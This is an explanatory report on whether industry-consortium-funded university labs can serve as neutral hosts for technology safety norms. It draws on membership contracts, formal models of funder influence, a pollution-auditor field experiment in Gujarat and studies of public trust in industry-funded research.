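# University labs funded by industry consortia as neutral conveners on technology safety norms

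## What consortium-funded labs are and what they are asked to do

A consortium-funded lab is a university research group funded mainly by several companies, usually competitors, that pay to be members and get agreed rights in return, such as a committee seat or early data. These labs mostly do precompetitive research, which is work that rivals do jointly because none of them expects to win customers by doing it alone. Some labs also act as conveners, bringing rivals, regulators and critics together to reach a shared position without having the power to impose one. On safety questions, the hoped-for outcome is a safety norm, a shared expectation about safe practice that can range from an informal recommendation to a published technical standard.

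The demand for such a host arises because the companies that make a product hold much of the evidence about how safely it works and are reluctant to show it to each other. Driver assistance in cars, which a consortium at MIT also studies, is one example. To learn whether automatic emergency braking prevents crashes, a researcher needs carmakers' records of which vehicles have it, and crash records held by the police and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Nine carmakers and NHTSA pooled their data in a partnership called PARTS. According to NHTSA's *PARTS* page, the carmakers supplied data on about 98 million vehicles and NHTSA supplied 21.1 million crash reports. The combined data allowed analysts to work out that automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes in half.

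AI companies also keep much of the relevant evidence to themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much AI developers disclose, gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly scored companies. Still, developers were most opaque about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release, the last of which safety researchers would want to study.

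Perkmann and Schildt (2015), in *Open data partnerships between firms and universities*, studied the Structural Genomics Consortium, through which companies work with academic scientists and all the results become public. A firm that reveals which research problems it is working on may help its competitors. The consortium's staff acted as intermediaries so that firms could disclose problems at less risk, which Perkmann and Schildt call "mediated revealing". It is uncertain how far this carries over to safety, because plaintiffs and regulators can use an injury record as well as rivals can.

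In February 2026, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% doubted that the government could regulate it effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). People have more confidence in universities. In University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of 47 countries, between 78% and 88% of people had moderate to high confidence in universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest. In advanced economies, 64% had the same confidence in big technology companies.

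A company has an obvious reason to want a university's name on the work, but the respondents were rating universities in general, not university labs that technology companies pay for. The same survey asked about eight assurances that might make people more willing to trust an AI system, and checking by an independent third party came last, at 74%, which is discouraging for labs that hope to be neutral hosts. Americans do not seem to mind industry funding itself. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 52% supported it for AI research and 24% opposed it, though supporting the funding does not mean believing the results.

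### From membership agreement to publication

UIDP (2017), an association of universities and companies, described designs ranging from simple gift-like programmes with no exclusive benefits to large ones with several tiers and access to research before publication. Two sets of published terms cover much of that range. The *Membership Agreement* is the contract that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) requires at its Industry–University Cooperative Research Centers. Stanford University's *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (2019) is the policy for its company-membership programmes.

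A company joins by signing the agreement, and NSF's text is not negotiable. Provisions specific to one centre go into its bylaws, which the academic directors and the members' board must both approve. Under its *Guidelines*, Stanford University also wants contracts to be uniform within a programme, so no company can bargain for better terms than its rivals.

The annual fee is often small by corporate standards. MIT CAMS, a cybersecurity consortium, lists a fee of $45,000 a year on its *Join Us* page, or $35,000 for companies that commit to three years. The Center for Child Injury Prevention Studies (CChIPS), an NSF-founded centre at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and Ohio State University, charged full voting members $50,000, according to its annual report (CChIPS, 2014). According to the centre's *Operations* page, 77% of a large company's fee goes to research and the rest to administration.

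Each member of an NSF center then names one person to the industry advisory board, which serves as the steering committee. A member's number of votes usually depends on its fee, but NSF's *Joining a Center* page gives a limit of two, however much a company pays.

The two models differ most over who chooses the projects. Under the NSF contract, the board "primarily makes recommendations" about research, while NSF's guidance for prospective members describes the board as ranking and selecting projects. Practice at CChIPS seems closer to the guidance. Members set the year's research agenda at a spring meeting, using voting points that depend on membership level, and in the autumn they decide which short proposals can become full proposals.

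Stanford faculty choose the topics, methods and participants, and members may only make suggestions. The programme pools members' fees, and no company can attach a work plan or deliverables to its money. A member may pay extra and ask that the money support a particular research area or a named professor, but the programme's director decides. It is hard to judge from a policy document how much influence a suggestion has when extra money comes with it. Reporters for The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* contacted 18 faculty members of the university's AI lab about its programme. All were unaware of it, did not reply or declined to comment.

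Companies that pay more can get much more say over the research questions than they would by making suggestions. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI offers founding membership at $5 million a year. In return, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program* (2025), the company gets a yearly fund of $1.155 million for customised research and other activities that match its own AI priorities.

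The published terms include little about access to members' data. The NSF contract does not require members to share any. Stanford's policy makes research using members' confidential data harder, because it rules out confidentiality agreements when the data are so central to a project that a researcher without access could not participate fully. The rule is a sensible protection for students, but it would obstruct a study of rival companies' incident records.

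PARTS lets carmakers pool data without showing it to their rivals. Each carmaker sends its data to MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, whose analysts combine and study it (MITRE, 2025). Every participant gets the same anonymous, aggregated results, plus a private benchmark comparing its own vehicles with the average. PARTS is not a consortium-funded lab, since the US Department of Transportation pays for all of it, but a university host would need a similar procedure.

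NSF centres let members read papers before publication. Members may request a delay in writing, with reasons, but cannot forbid publication. Each centre sets the maximum delay in its contract, and NSF (2020) gives 90 days as typical. A delay of that length does little harm if the reason is a patent filing, but it is a long time if the paper reports a hazard. Stanford's policy contains no such review and requires programmes to release results to members and non-members alike.

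Members of an NSF centre also get royalty-free licences to inventions that the universities own, although a centre can choose to put its work in the public domain instead. Stanford's affiliates get no special rights to inventions.

Members can also leave, and an NSF member needs only to give written notice. An evaluation of the centres, NSF (2017), found that members stayed 3.8 years on average and tended to leave sooner where fees were higher. Directors are therefore always looking for renewals. A company that dislikes a line of research doesn't need a veto because it can leave, and directors know this when they plan the next year's work.

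### Neutrality among members, and between industry and public

Most of these clauses protect members from one another. Uniform contracts, capped votes and equal access to results make it harder for one company to use the lab to its own advantage. Careful drafting can do much to secure this neutrality among members.

A lab can be neutral among its member companies without being neutral between the industry and the public. For example, nine carmakers could have equal say in a lab that never studies a question carmakers dislike. At PARTS, every participant, including the regulator, has one vote, and nothing goes ahead unless all agree. This rule keeps the big makers from overruling a small one, but it also lets any single maker stop a study and keeps the regulator from insisting on one. The University of Maryland's *Convening Tool*, a guide to climate work on campus, recommends universities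 as a "neutral and respected platform" but doesn't specify which kind of neutrality.

A mixed board helps somewhat. At one point the 22 board members at CChIPS included the top five carmakers and two of the three largest makers of children's products, as well as the largest US car insurer and the road-safety regulator. An insurer has a financial interest in reducing injuries, which can conflict with a manufacturer's financial interests. But a mixed board helps less if some members cannot vote, and in 2014 the reduced-fee membership for government bodies and non-profits did not include a vote.

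### How these labs differ from other bodies

In a single-sponsor lab, one company commissions the work. Stanford University's *Industrial Affiliate Programs FAQs* page lists the usual terms as a statement of work, a budget and a fixed period, with the sponsor paying the full cost and typically getting an option to license the results. The sponsor has more control than any consortium member, but if the authors disclose the funding, readers of the paper can at least tell which company chose the question.

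A trade association also depends on fees from competitors, but its staff work openly for the members' interests. Some industries set up a self-regulatory organisation, which writes rules for its own members and may enforce them. A consortium-funded lab has no such power, and in principle its researchers' first duty is to the evidence.

A standards body writes technical documents by a formal procedure. Contreras (2019) quotes the definition in US law, which calls for "openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process, and consensus". The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers, gives a historical criterion for balance in safety standards: no single interest category makes up more than a third of the committee (ANSI, 2021). An advisory board made up only of manufacturers would not meet that criterion. Having "standards organisation" in its name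 does not guarantee that a group meets the legal definition. Contreras describes a competition-law case in which the US Department of Justice argued in 2019 that the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, a group of security-software companies and others, might not meet it.

A government institute runs on public money, and its staff answer to elected officials. It doesn't depend on members' fees, but it may still depend on companies for data. For example, the government pays for PARTS, but carmakers take part voluntarily and can leave at any time.

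### From a finding to a binding rule

A lab's finding binds nobody, but it can become binding in stages, with different people in charge at each one. The finding that automatic braking halves rear-end crashes is a result. If the researchers, or participants in a meeting they convene, then urge carmakers to fit the system to every model, that is a recommendation, which companies are free to ignore. A committee might then publish a technical standard specifying how well the brakes must perform and how to test them.

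ANSI (2022) and the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade both define compliance with a standard as voluntary and compliance with a technical regulation as mandatory. Governments issue the regulations, but they often draw on existing standards. In Circular A-119, OMB, the White House budget office, aims to keep US agencies from relying on standards of their own where voluntary ones would do. A figure that a committee settled on over several meetings can therefore become law, which is one reason for companies to care who is on the committee.

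The stages need not come in order. Companies sometimes adopt a recommendation directly, and a regulator can act on a result without waiting for a standard. University researchers can complete the first two stages on their own but depend on others for the later ones.

### Three tests of a credible host

The first thing to check is independence, meaning whether the lab's researchers can publish a finding that hurts the companies funding them and whether the lab survives doing so. A lab passes if members cannot block or reword results, publication delays are short, no single member's departure would close it, and it has published something its members disliked. It fails if members hold a veto or if its results show a funding effect, which is a measured tendency for research to favour its funders' interests. The strictest safeguard is a firewall, a set of rules that keeps funders from choosing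 studies, supervising them or reviewing results. NSF's model has no firewall, because members choose the studies and can review the results. Stanford's rules come fairly close to one on paper.

Agenda-setting means deciding which questions researchers study. A lab passes this test if non-members can add questions to the agenda and get them funded, including questions the members would rather avoid. Mixed funding, in which industry and public or charitable sources pay for the same programme, is one way to make that possible. A lab fails if awkward questions never come up. This failure is hard to spot because every published study may be sound. It can happen without anyone steering a project, through a process called industrial selection, in which companies shift a field's findings by funding researchers whose honest methods already tend to give favourable results.

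CChIPS, however, says its research is relevant and gets used in products because its members help set the agenda. If that is right, a lab that doesn't let members help choose its research questions may produce more balanced work that nobody uses.

Track record therefore needs its own test. A lab passes if an outsider can trace one of its results to a changed product, recommendation, standard or regulation, and has some reason to think the change would not have happened anyway. Publications, well-attended meetings and satisfied members are not enough. CChIPS, for example, has completed more than 215 projects since 2005, but to pass it would have to point to a child seat, crash-test procedure or rule that is different because of one of them.

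## What formal models predict about jointly funded research

A consortium-funded lab passes the independence test only if it can survive publishing something its members dislike. Having many members should help, because no single one pays enough to close the lab by leaving. How much it helps depends on whether the members would leave together, as simple arithmetic with numbers invented for illustration shows.

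### How much protection many members give

Suppose a lab has n members paying equal fees, and each one leaves with probability p after an unwelcome finding. On average the lab loses a share p of its income, whether it has two members or two hundred. The number of members affects only how far the loss can stray from that average:

variance of the share lost = p(1 − p)[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

Here r is the correlation between the members' decisions. It is 0 if they decide independently and 1 if they all stay or all go. With 20 members and a 10% chance of each one leaving, the average loss is always 10% of income, but the spread varies a lot:

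| Correlation between exits (r) | Standard deviation of the loss, as a share of income | Independent members that would give the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 22% | about 2 |
| 1 | 30% | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, 20 members spread the risk about as well as two independent members would. Recruiting more members hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would only lower the standard deviation to 21%.

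A finding about one company's product is close to the best case for the lab. That company may leave, and the lab would lose 5% of its income, but the company's rivals have no reason to follow and may even be pleased. A finding that every member's product is dangerous gives them all the same reason to leave, so p probably rises along with r. Having many funders therefore protects a lab when a finding angers one company, but not when it harms an interest that the companies share.

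The arithmetic also suggests that a record of no departures is weak evidence that a lab's funding is secure. If members decide independently, there is only a 12% chance that all 20 stay after an unwelcome finding, so a lab that publishes such findings should lose a member or two fairly often. If they all move together, there is a 90% chance that nobody leaves and a 10% chance that everybody does. In that case, a lab could publish several unwelcome papers without losing anyone, then lose every member after the next one and have to close.

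Unequal fees increase the standard deviation. If one member pays half the budget and 19 others split the rest, it is 15% even when all members decide independently, about twice the figure for equal fees. This matters for programmes that charge more for founding membership.

This crude model leaves out reserves, multi-year commitments and public money, all of which soften the loss. More seriously, it assumes the lab publishes the finding. If the director avoids the topic, no funder leaves and there is no loss to measure.

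### How companies choose a host

Companies also decide which host to approach. In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyzed how the owner of an idea, the "sponsor", would choose among outside bodies that could endorse it. A tough certifier is more likely to refuse, but its endorsement persuades more people. Their work deals largely with technical standards. In the case of a safety norm, a carmaker (the sponsor) might ask a university lab (the certifier) to endorse its method of testing driver assistance, and regulators and buyers would then have to decide whether to rely on that method.

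In the model, users gain a + b + c if they adopt the proposal. Everyone can see the proposal's apparent strength, a, but only the certifier can discover its hidden quality, b. The last term, c, is what the sponsor concedes to users, such as free licences or, for a safety test, a stricter pass mark. Concessions reduce the sponsor's profit, π. The certifier cares about the users' gain plus α times the sponsor's profit, so a higher α means the certifier is friendlier to the sponsor.

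The sponsor moves first, choosing a certifier and a concession. The certifier then learns b and endorses the proposal if a + b + c + απ is at least zero. Finally the users, who know how friendly the certifier is but cannot see b, decide whether to adopt. They have to allow for the fact that a friendly certifier lets some bad proposals through. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, write b* for the lowest hidden quality that the certifier would accept. Users adopt an endorsed proposal if

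a + c + E[b | b ≥ b*] ≥ 0

where the last term is the average hidden quality of everything the certifier would endorse. For any given concession, the sponsor's best choice is the friendliest certifier that still meets this condition.

Suppose b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, a is −0.3, and the sponsor earns 1 from adoption and concedes nothing. A certifier that cares only about users (α = 0) endorses when b is at least 0.3, which happens 35% of the time. One that weighs the sponsor's profit equally with the users' gain (α = 1) endorses 85% of the time, but those proposals leave users worse off by 0.15 on average, so users ignore its endorsement. At α = 0.7, the certifier endorses when b is at least −0.4, which happens 70% of the time. Users then break even on average, so they are just willing to follow its endorsement.

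So the sponsor picks the certifier with α = 0.7, which doubles its chance of success compared with the strictest one. Half of the proposals this certifier endorses are worse for users than doing nothing. Users are still right to rely on its endorsement, because the gains from the good half offset the losses from the bad half.

Concessions can raise the sponsor's expected profit. If giving users 0.1 costs the sponsor 0.1 of profit, users will accept a lower cut-off, the chance of endorsement rises to 80%, and expected profit goes from 0.70 to 0.72. The proposal's apparent strength, a, also matters. If a is −0.1 instead of −0.3, the sponsor can use a certifier as friendly as α = 0.9. Lerner and Tirole prove more generally that sponsors of stronger proposals choose friendlier certifiers and concede less.

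Applied to university labs, the model predicts that companies will choose a host just independent enough for its audience to believe. It also predicts that companies will voluntarily move to stricter hosts if regulators and the public become harder to convince.

That prediction depends on the audience knowing how friendly the host is, which is doubtful here. The public trusts universities in general, and few people can know the terms on which a particular lab takes company money. If users in the example believe α is 0.7 when it is really 1, they adopt the proposals and lose 0.15 on average. A lab can erode its university's reputation in this way without lying.

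The number of possible hosts also matters. The basic model assumes that a sponsor can find a certifier with whatever degree of friendliness it wants. In the working-paper version, Lerner and Tirole show that a sponsor with fewer certifiers to choose from must concede more than it would like. Only a few university labs may have the expertise to host work on a given safety question, so those labs could have more bargaining power than their budgets suggest. But a lab worried about funding renewals may be unwilling to use it.

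Chiao and colleagues tested the model on about 60 bodies that set technical standards. They scored each body's friendliness to sponsors from 0 to 4, giving one point each for being a special-interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by simple majority and being founded after 1995. They also scored the concessions each body required on a scale of 0 to 2, based on licensing terms and binding dispute resolution. The correlation between the scores was −0.53, so bodies friendlier to sponsors tended to require fewer concessions, as the model predicts. The bodies that required free licences had an average friendliness score of 0.6, compared with 1.6 for the rest.

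That correlation is only indirect evidence about safety norms, because nearly all the bodies worked in electronics, telecommunications or computing, and the concessions concerned patents. In a revised version of their paper, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006) add that they could study only bodies that had survived and cannot say how representative the sample is.

### How honest researchers can produce a skewed field

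In the forum-shopping model, somebody is knowingly lenient towards the sponsor. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, show that a whole field can drift towards conclusions that suit industry even when nobody in it is knowingly lenient.

One formal model is based on a dispute among cardiologists in the 1970s and 1980s over how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A group around Bernard Lown at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which takes years to measure. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick measure. Those researchers published more, wrote the textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and the quick measure became the default. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths found that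 the drugs sharply increased them.

Morganroth's views stayed the same after he took company money, but Winkle's changed. Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

In Holman and Bruner's simulation, 20 researchers compare giving a drug with withholding it. Withholding it succeeds 50% of the time, and giving it succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher measures success slightly differently, so some methods make the drug look better than it is. Researchers test whichever option they think is better, share their results and update their beliefs rationally. They begin with 50 to 100 trials per round. From time to time a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, most often a productive one.

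The company funds anyone whose method puts the drug's success rate above 48%. The money pays for 20 extra trials per round in one version of the model and 100 in another. With 100 extra, a researcher who would have run 75 trials runs 175 and is more than twice as likely to pass the method on to a newcomer. Funding makes the group less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding lowers the chance further, even though the money never directly changes anyone's beliefs or methods.

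The effect depends on researchers using different methods. If they all used the same one, the company would have nobody to favour. If the methods vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, about one researcher in 740 clears the 48% threshold, compared with about three in 20 at a standard deviation of 0.03. Disagreement over methods is common when a technology is new, which is also when companies tend to look for a neutral host.

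Mixed funding can backfire in this model, though it looks like the obvious remedy. Holman and Bruner add a public funder that supports anyone who runs at least 75 trials per round. A researcher who can run only 60 alone gets no public money, but one who runs 20 more with industry funding reaches 80 and qualifies. The group then does worse than it would without the public funder. It does much better if the public funder doesn't count industry-funded trials when judging applicants.

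Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in this model knows in advance how every researcher's method will turn out, which no company could. They built a version with 100 scientists in which the company has to learn from results whom to fund. The company still pulled the field away from the truth, and did so more easily when methods were more varied. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect. They also doubt that a public funder could reliably tell which work industry had paid for, because disclosure is patchy.

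Both models treat industry as one funder with one preference. That assumption roughly fits a consortium whose members all make the same product, but it may not fit one that also includes insurers, because insurers and manufacturers may prefer different methods. The models also describe a whole field rather than a single lab, although in a narrow specialty one lab can train a large share of the newcomers.

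If the models are right, even a strict firewall does not remove all funder influence, because companies still choose which lab to join. They can pick one whose usual methods suit them and then leave it alone, so everyone at the lab could truthfully say that no funder had ever interfered.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies already fund selectively. They point out that Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or facilitated research on labels and prompts that discourage users from sharing bad content, which focuses on users' behaviour rather than product design. This would fit industrial selection, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that outside researchers study users because companies won't let them study product design.

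### How true findings can mislead

A company can benefit from research without funding it. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modelled "selective sharing", in which propagandists pass real, independent results on to policy makers but leave out the ones that don't help their case.

One simulation has 20 scientists in a ring, each sharing results with two neighbours. Action A works half the time. Action B works 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, those who favour B try it ten times and update their beliefs. Policy makers start with 25% confidence in B on average, run no tests, and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the results and sends policy makers every result in which B worked fewer than five times out of ten.

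With these settings, B falls short of five successes by chance about 26% of the time, so when all 20 scientists test it, about five typically get misleading results. A policy maker who hears ten average results goes from 25% confidence in B to about 71%. When the propagandist adds the five misleading results, confidence drops to about 9%. Over many rounds, the scientists can become nearly certain of the truth while the policy makers become nearly certain of the opposite. To avoid that, a policy maker would have to listen to about 16 of the 20 scientists.

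Some of this effect comes from counting the same result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues reran the simulations without the repetition and found a similar but weaker effect. Without the repetition, confidence in the worked round would end at about 34%, and listening to nine scientists would be enough to reach the truth eventually.

Large studies are the best defence in the model, because they rarely come out wrong by chance and so leave the propagandist little to share. Consortia may lack this defence, since fees of around $50,000 and a yearly vote on short proposals seem likely to produce many small projects. Members who see papers early also get a head start in promoting the ones they like. They could promote the lab's work selectively even if the lab were completely independent.

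In another version of the model, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked results at random, and fairness never helped. A convener that gives both sides equal time at every meeting, however lopsided the evidence, risks causing the same delay, which in a safety dispute usually benefits the companies selling the product.

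Weatherall and colleagues think such simulations show what could really happen, and they rely on historical evidence to argue that it did. None of the models can measure how large these effects are in a real field.

### Predictions that evidence could contradict

If members withdraw their funding over findings that hurt them, the number of members should affect whether a lab publishes findings about one company, but hardly affect whether it publishes findings about a whole industry. Labs whose members have conflicting interests should publish more industry-wide findings. A lab with 20 similar members that regularly published such findings and kept its funding would count against the prediction.

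The forum-shopping model implies that hosts adopt stricter rules when their audience becomes harder to convince, and that companies with weak safety cases choose stricter hosts than companies with strong ones. If companies with weak cases go to lenient hosts and the audience still believes the results, the audience is misjudging the hosts.

If companies share research selectively, their submissions to regulators should cite small, favourable studies more heavily than the full record justifies.

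Industrial selection predicts that company-funded research will favour the funder even when it is well done, and reviews of medical research report this pattern. Industrial selection also predicts that researchers used the favourable methods before any company paid them. If their results shift only after they receive the money, something other than selection caused the shift. The clearest test is to keep the same people and change who pays them, as economists did with pollution auditors in India.

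## Controlled experiments on who pays the checker and whom people believe

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed who chose and paid the auditors who measure factory pollution, then compared the auditors' figures with independent readings. Some auditors worked under two sets of rules at once.

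### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to file a yearly audit. Under the ordinary rules, a plant hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules already limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and they let the regulator bar auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

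These safeguards did little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator, the main reader of the reports, thought them useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. The law still required plants to file a report, so they kept shopping for lenient auditors even though the regulator no longer believed the results.

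The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. Duflo and colleagues chose about half at random to follow new rules for two years, while the rest kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
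- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this could happen. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings put 59% of them over it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

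Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings under the new rules fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Industrial selection may still shape a research field, but terms of payment and oversight can also change what the same people report.

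Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre. At plants whose waste water got no further treatment, the legal limit was 30 and the average reading was 191, so a plant could improve a lot and still break the law. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance.

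Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for these plants, so they had the most to fear from accurate reports. Part of the average effect comes from a few extreme readings among plants still under the old rules. Capping those readings at the 99th percentile shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

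### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes, so the experiment cannot show what pooled payment does by itself. Reported pollution at these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Extra income alone probably didn't make auditors more honest, because audit firms that earned it under the new rules still reported differently at their old-rules plants.

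Duflo and colleagues argue that a central pool would probably not work without random assignment, because plants could still shop for a favourable auditor. Pooled payment is the part of the package that consortium-funded labs already have, and they mostly lack the rest:

| Gujarat reform | Closest equivalent in a consortium-funded lab |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of the auditor | None, since companies choose which lab to join |
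| Flat fee from a central pool | Pooled membership fees |
| Unannounced repeat readings | Peer review, which rarely repeats the measurements |
| Higher pay for accuracy | None |

Even the pooled payment in Gujarat differed from a consortium's. The researchers raised the money themselves, so an unhappy plant could not shrink the pool. Consortium members supply the pool and can stop paying, and at many centres they also vote on projects. The plants in Gujarat lost the power to choose who checked them, which consortium members usually keep. A half-public institute for air pollution research, discussed later among the motor vehicle cases, goes further towards taking that choice away from companies.

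Auditing is also simpler than most safety research. The auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants by standard methods, so a second team could check their work in a day. A study of whether driver assistance makes drivers less attentive is much harder to check, because researchers can reasonably disagree about what to measure. The experiment therefore provides evidence about independence but little evidence about agenda-setting.

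Repeat checks would be the easiest part for a lab to copy. It could pay an outside team that reports to someone other than the consortium's members to rerun a random sample of its analyses. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the whole Gujarat reform at around $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the people doing the checks began to collude with the auditors.

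### How doctors judge industry-funded trials

A convener also needs people to believe its research, and doctors are a useful test because they can judge methods for themselves. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published an experiment in which 269 of 503 US internists took part, according to NEJM Clinician. Each doctor read three summaries of invented trials of invented drugs. The summaries varied in the quality of the trial's methods and in whether they named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large drug company or no one as the funder.

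The doctors recognised good methods but still found company-funded trials less credible than equally rigorous trials with NIH funding or no stated funder, as The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes. The commentary argues that this distrust could be rational, because a summary doesn't reveal whether a company withheld data, left negative trials unpublished or used a ghostwriter. It adds that examples of such conduct don't establish how much a doctor should discount company-funded trials.

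Two features of the design make the result harder to interpret. The company-funded version also gave the lead author a financial tie to the company, so the doctors may have been reacting to the author as well as the funder. They also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). Knowing this may have made them more suspicious than they would be at work.

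Two other randomised studies did not find the same discount. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014) found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019) found that disclosing industry funding made no detectable difference to how reliable or relevant Dutch psychiatrists thought a trial was. Psychiatrists who met with drug company representatives or received company money found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. A safety lab's expert audience often includes people with industry ties, so its approval may be a poor guide to how outsiders will react.

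### Whether partners and safeguards restore trust

The results for lay people are more consistent. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) recruited US adults online and told them about a research project planned by some combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The project concerned possible harm from trans fats in one experiment (526 people) and possible health benefits of genetically modified grain in another (627 people). Participants rated on a seven-point scale how fairly they expected the partners to behave, for example whether the partners would avoid bias or hide unwelcome findings.

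Including Kellogg's lowered the fairness rating by 0.92 points in the trans fat experiment and 0.73 in the grain experiment. Including the advocacy group raised it by 0.41 and 0.27. Including Purdue raised it by about 0.2 in both experiments, which could be chance, and including the government agency made almost no difference. People who gave lower fairness ratings were also less willing to use the results, for instance when deciding what to eat.

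These results are discouraging for companies that hope to gain credibility by working with a university. For trans fats, Purdue alone scored 5.17, Kellogg's alone scored 3.64, and the two together scored 4.23, so the partnership helped the company less than it hurt the university. Each figure comes from only 30 to 41 people, though the grain experiment produced a similar pattern. The public's high confidence in universities may therefore not extend to labs that companies fund.

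Besley and colleagues also asked 222 people to describe the trans fat partnership in their own words. When the partnership included Kellogg's, 77% made a negative comment, compared with 28% when it didn't. About 30% of those who read about Kellogg's thought the other partners might keep it in check, and they seemed more confident that Purdue could do this than that the agency or the advocacy group could. This is hard to reconcile with the ratings, in which the advocacy group helped most. Only one researcher coded the answers, so small differences may not mean much.

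A lab can't easily drop its industry partners, but it can adopt safeguards. Besley, Zahry and colleagues (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, tested a firewall between the researchers and the other partners, an independent advisory board, and a promise to publish all data and analyses. In their first experiment, with 1,263 people, having an industry partner lowered ratings by about one point on a seven-point scale. The firewall raised them by 0.42 points, the board by 0.28 and open data by 0.17, though the open-data gain could be due to chance.

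The second experiment, with 1,076 people, combined the safeguards. One was better than none, but two or three were no better than one. The highest-scoring partnership between Purdue and Kellogg's scored 5.20, below the 5.51 for the lowest-scoring partnership between Purdue and the advocacy group. This time open data seemed to help and the advisory board didn't, so the experiments do not show which safeguard is best. Only the firewall appeared to help in both experiments.

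The design may have made safeguards look weaker than they are. According to *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, all participants, including the comparison group, read that critics had complained about conflicts of interest and that the partners were putting a procedure in place to deal with them. The comparison group was not told what the procedure was. The descriptions were also brief, and a lab with a long record of using its safeguards might do better.

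None of these experiments compared funding from one company with funding from a group of rivals. People might trust a consortium more because its members can watch each other, or less because they share an interest in the result.

The experiments also did not involve AI. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them. The study was mainly about research with human participants and was not an experiment, but funding came up in the interviews. Three interviewees doubted the rigour or neutrality of research by AI companies. One of them, a policy manager at a non-profit, pays for student fellowships at universities, where researchers have ethics review and are more neutral. Fourteen of the 17 interviewees worked or studied at universities, so they are not the most impartial judges of academic neutrality.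 Another interviewee said that some people in AI safety are prejudiced against academic research.

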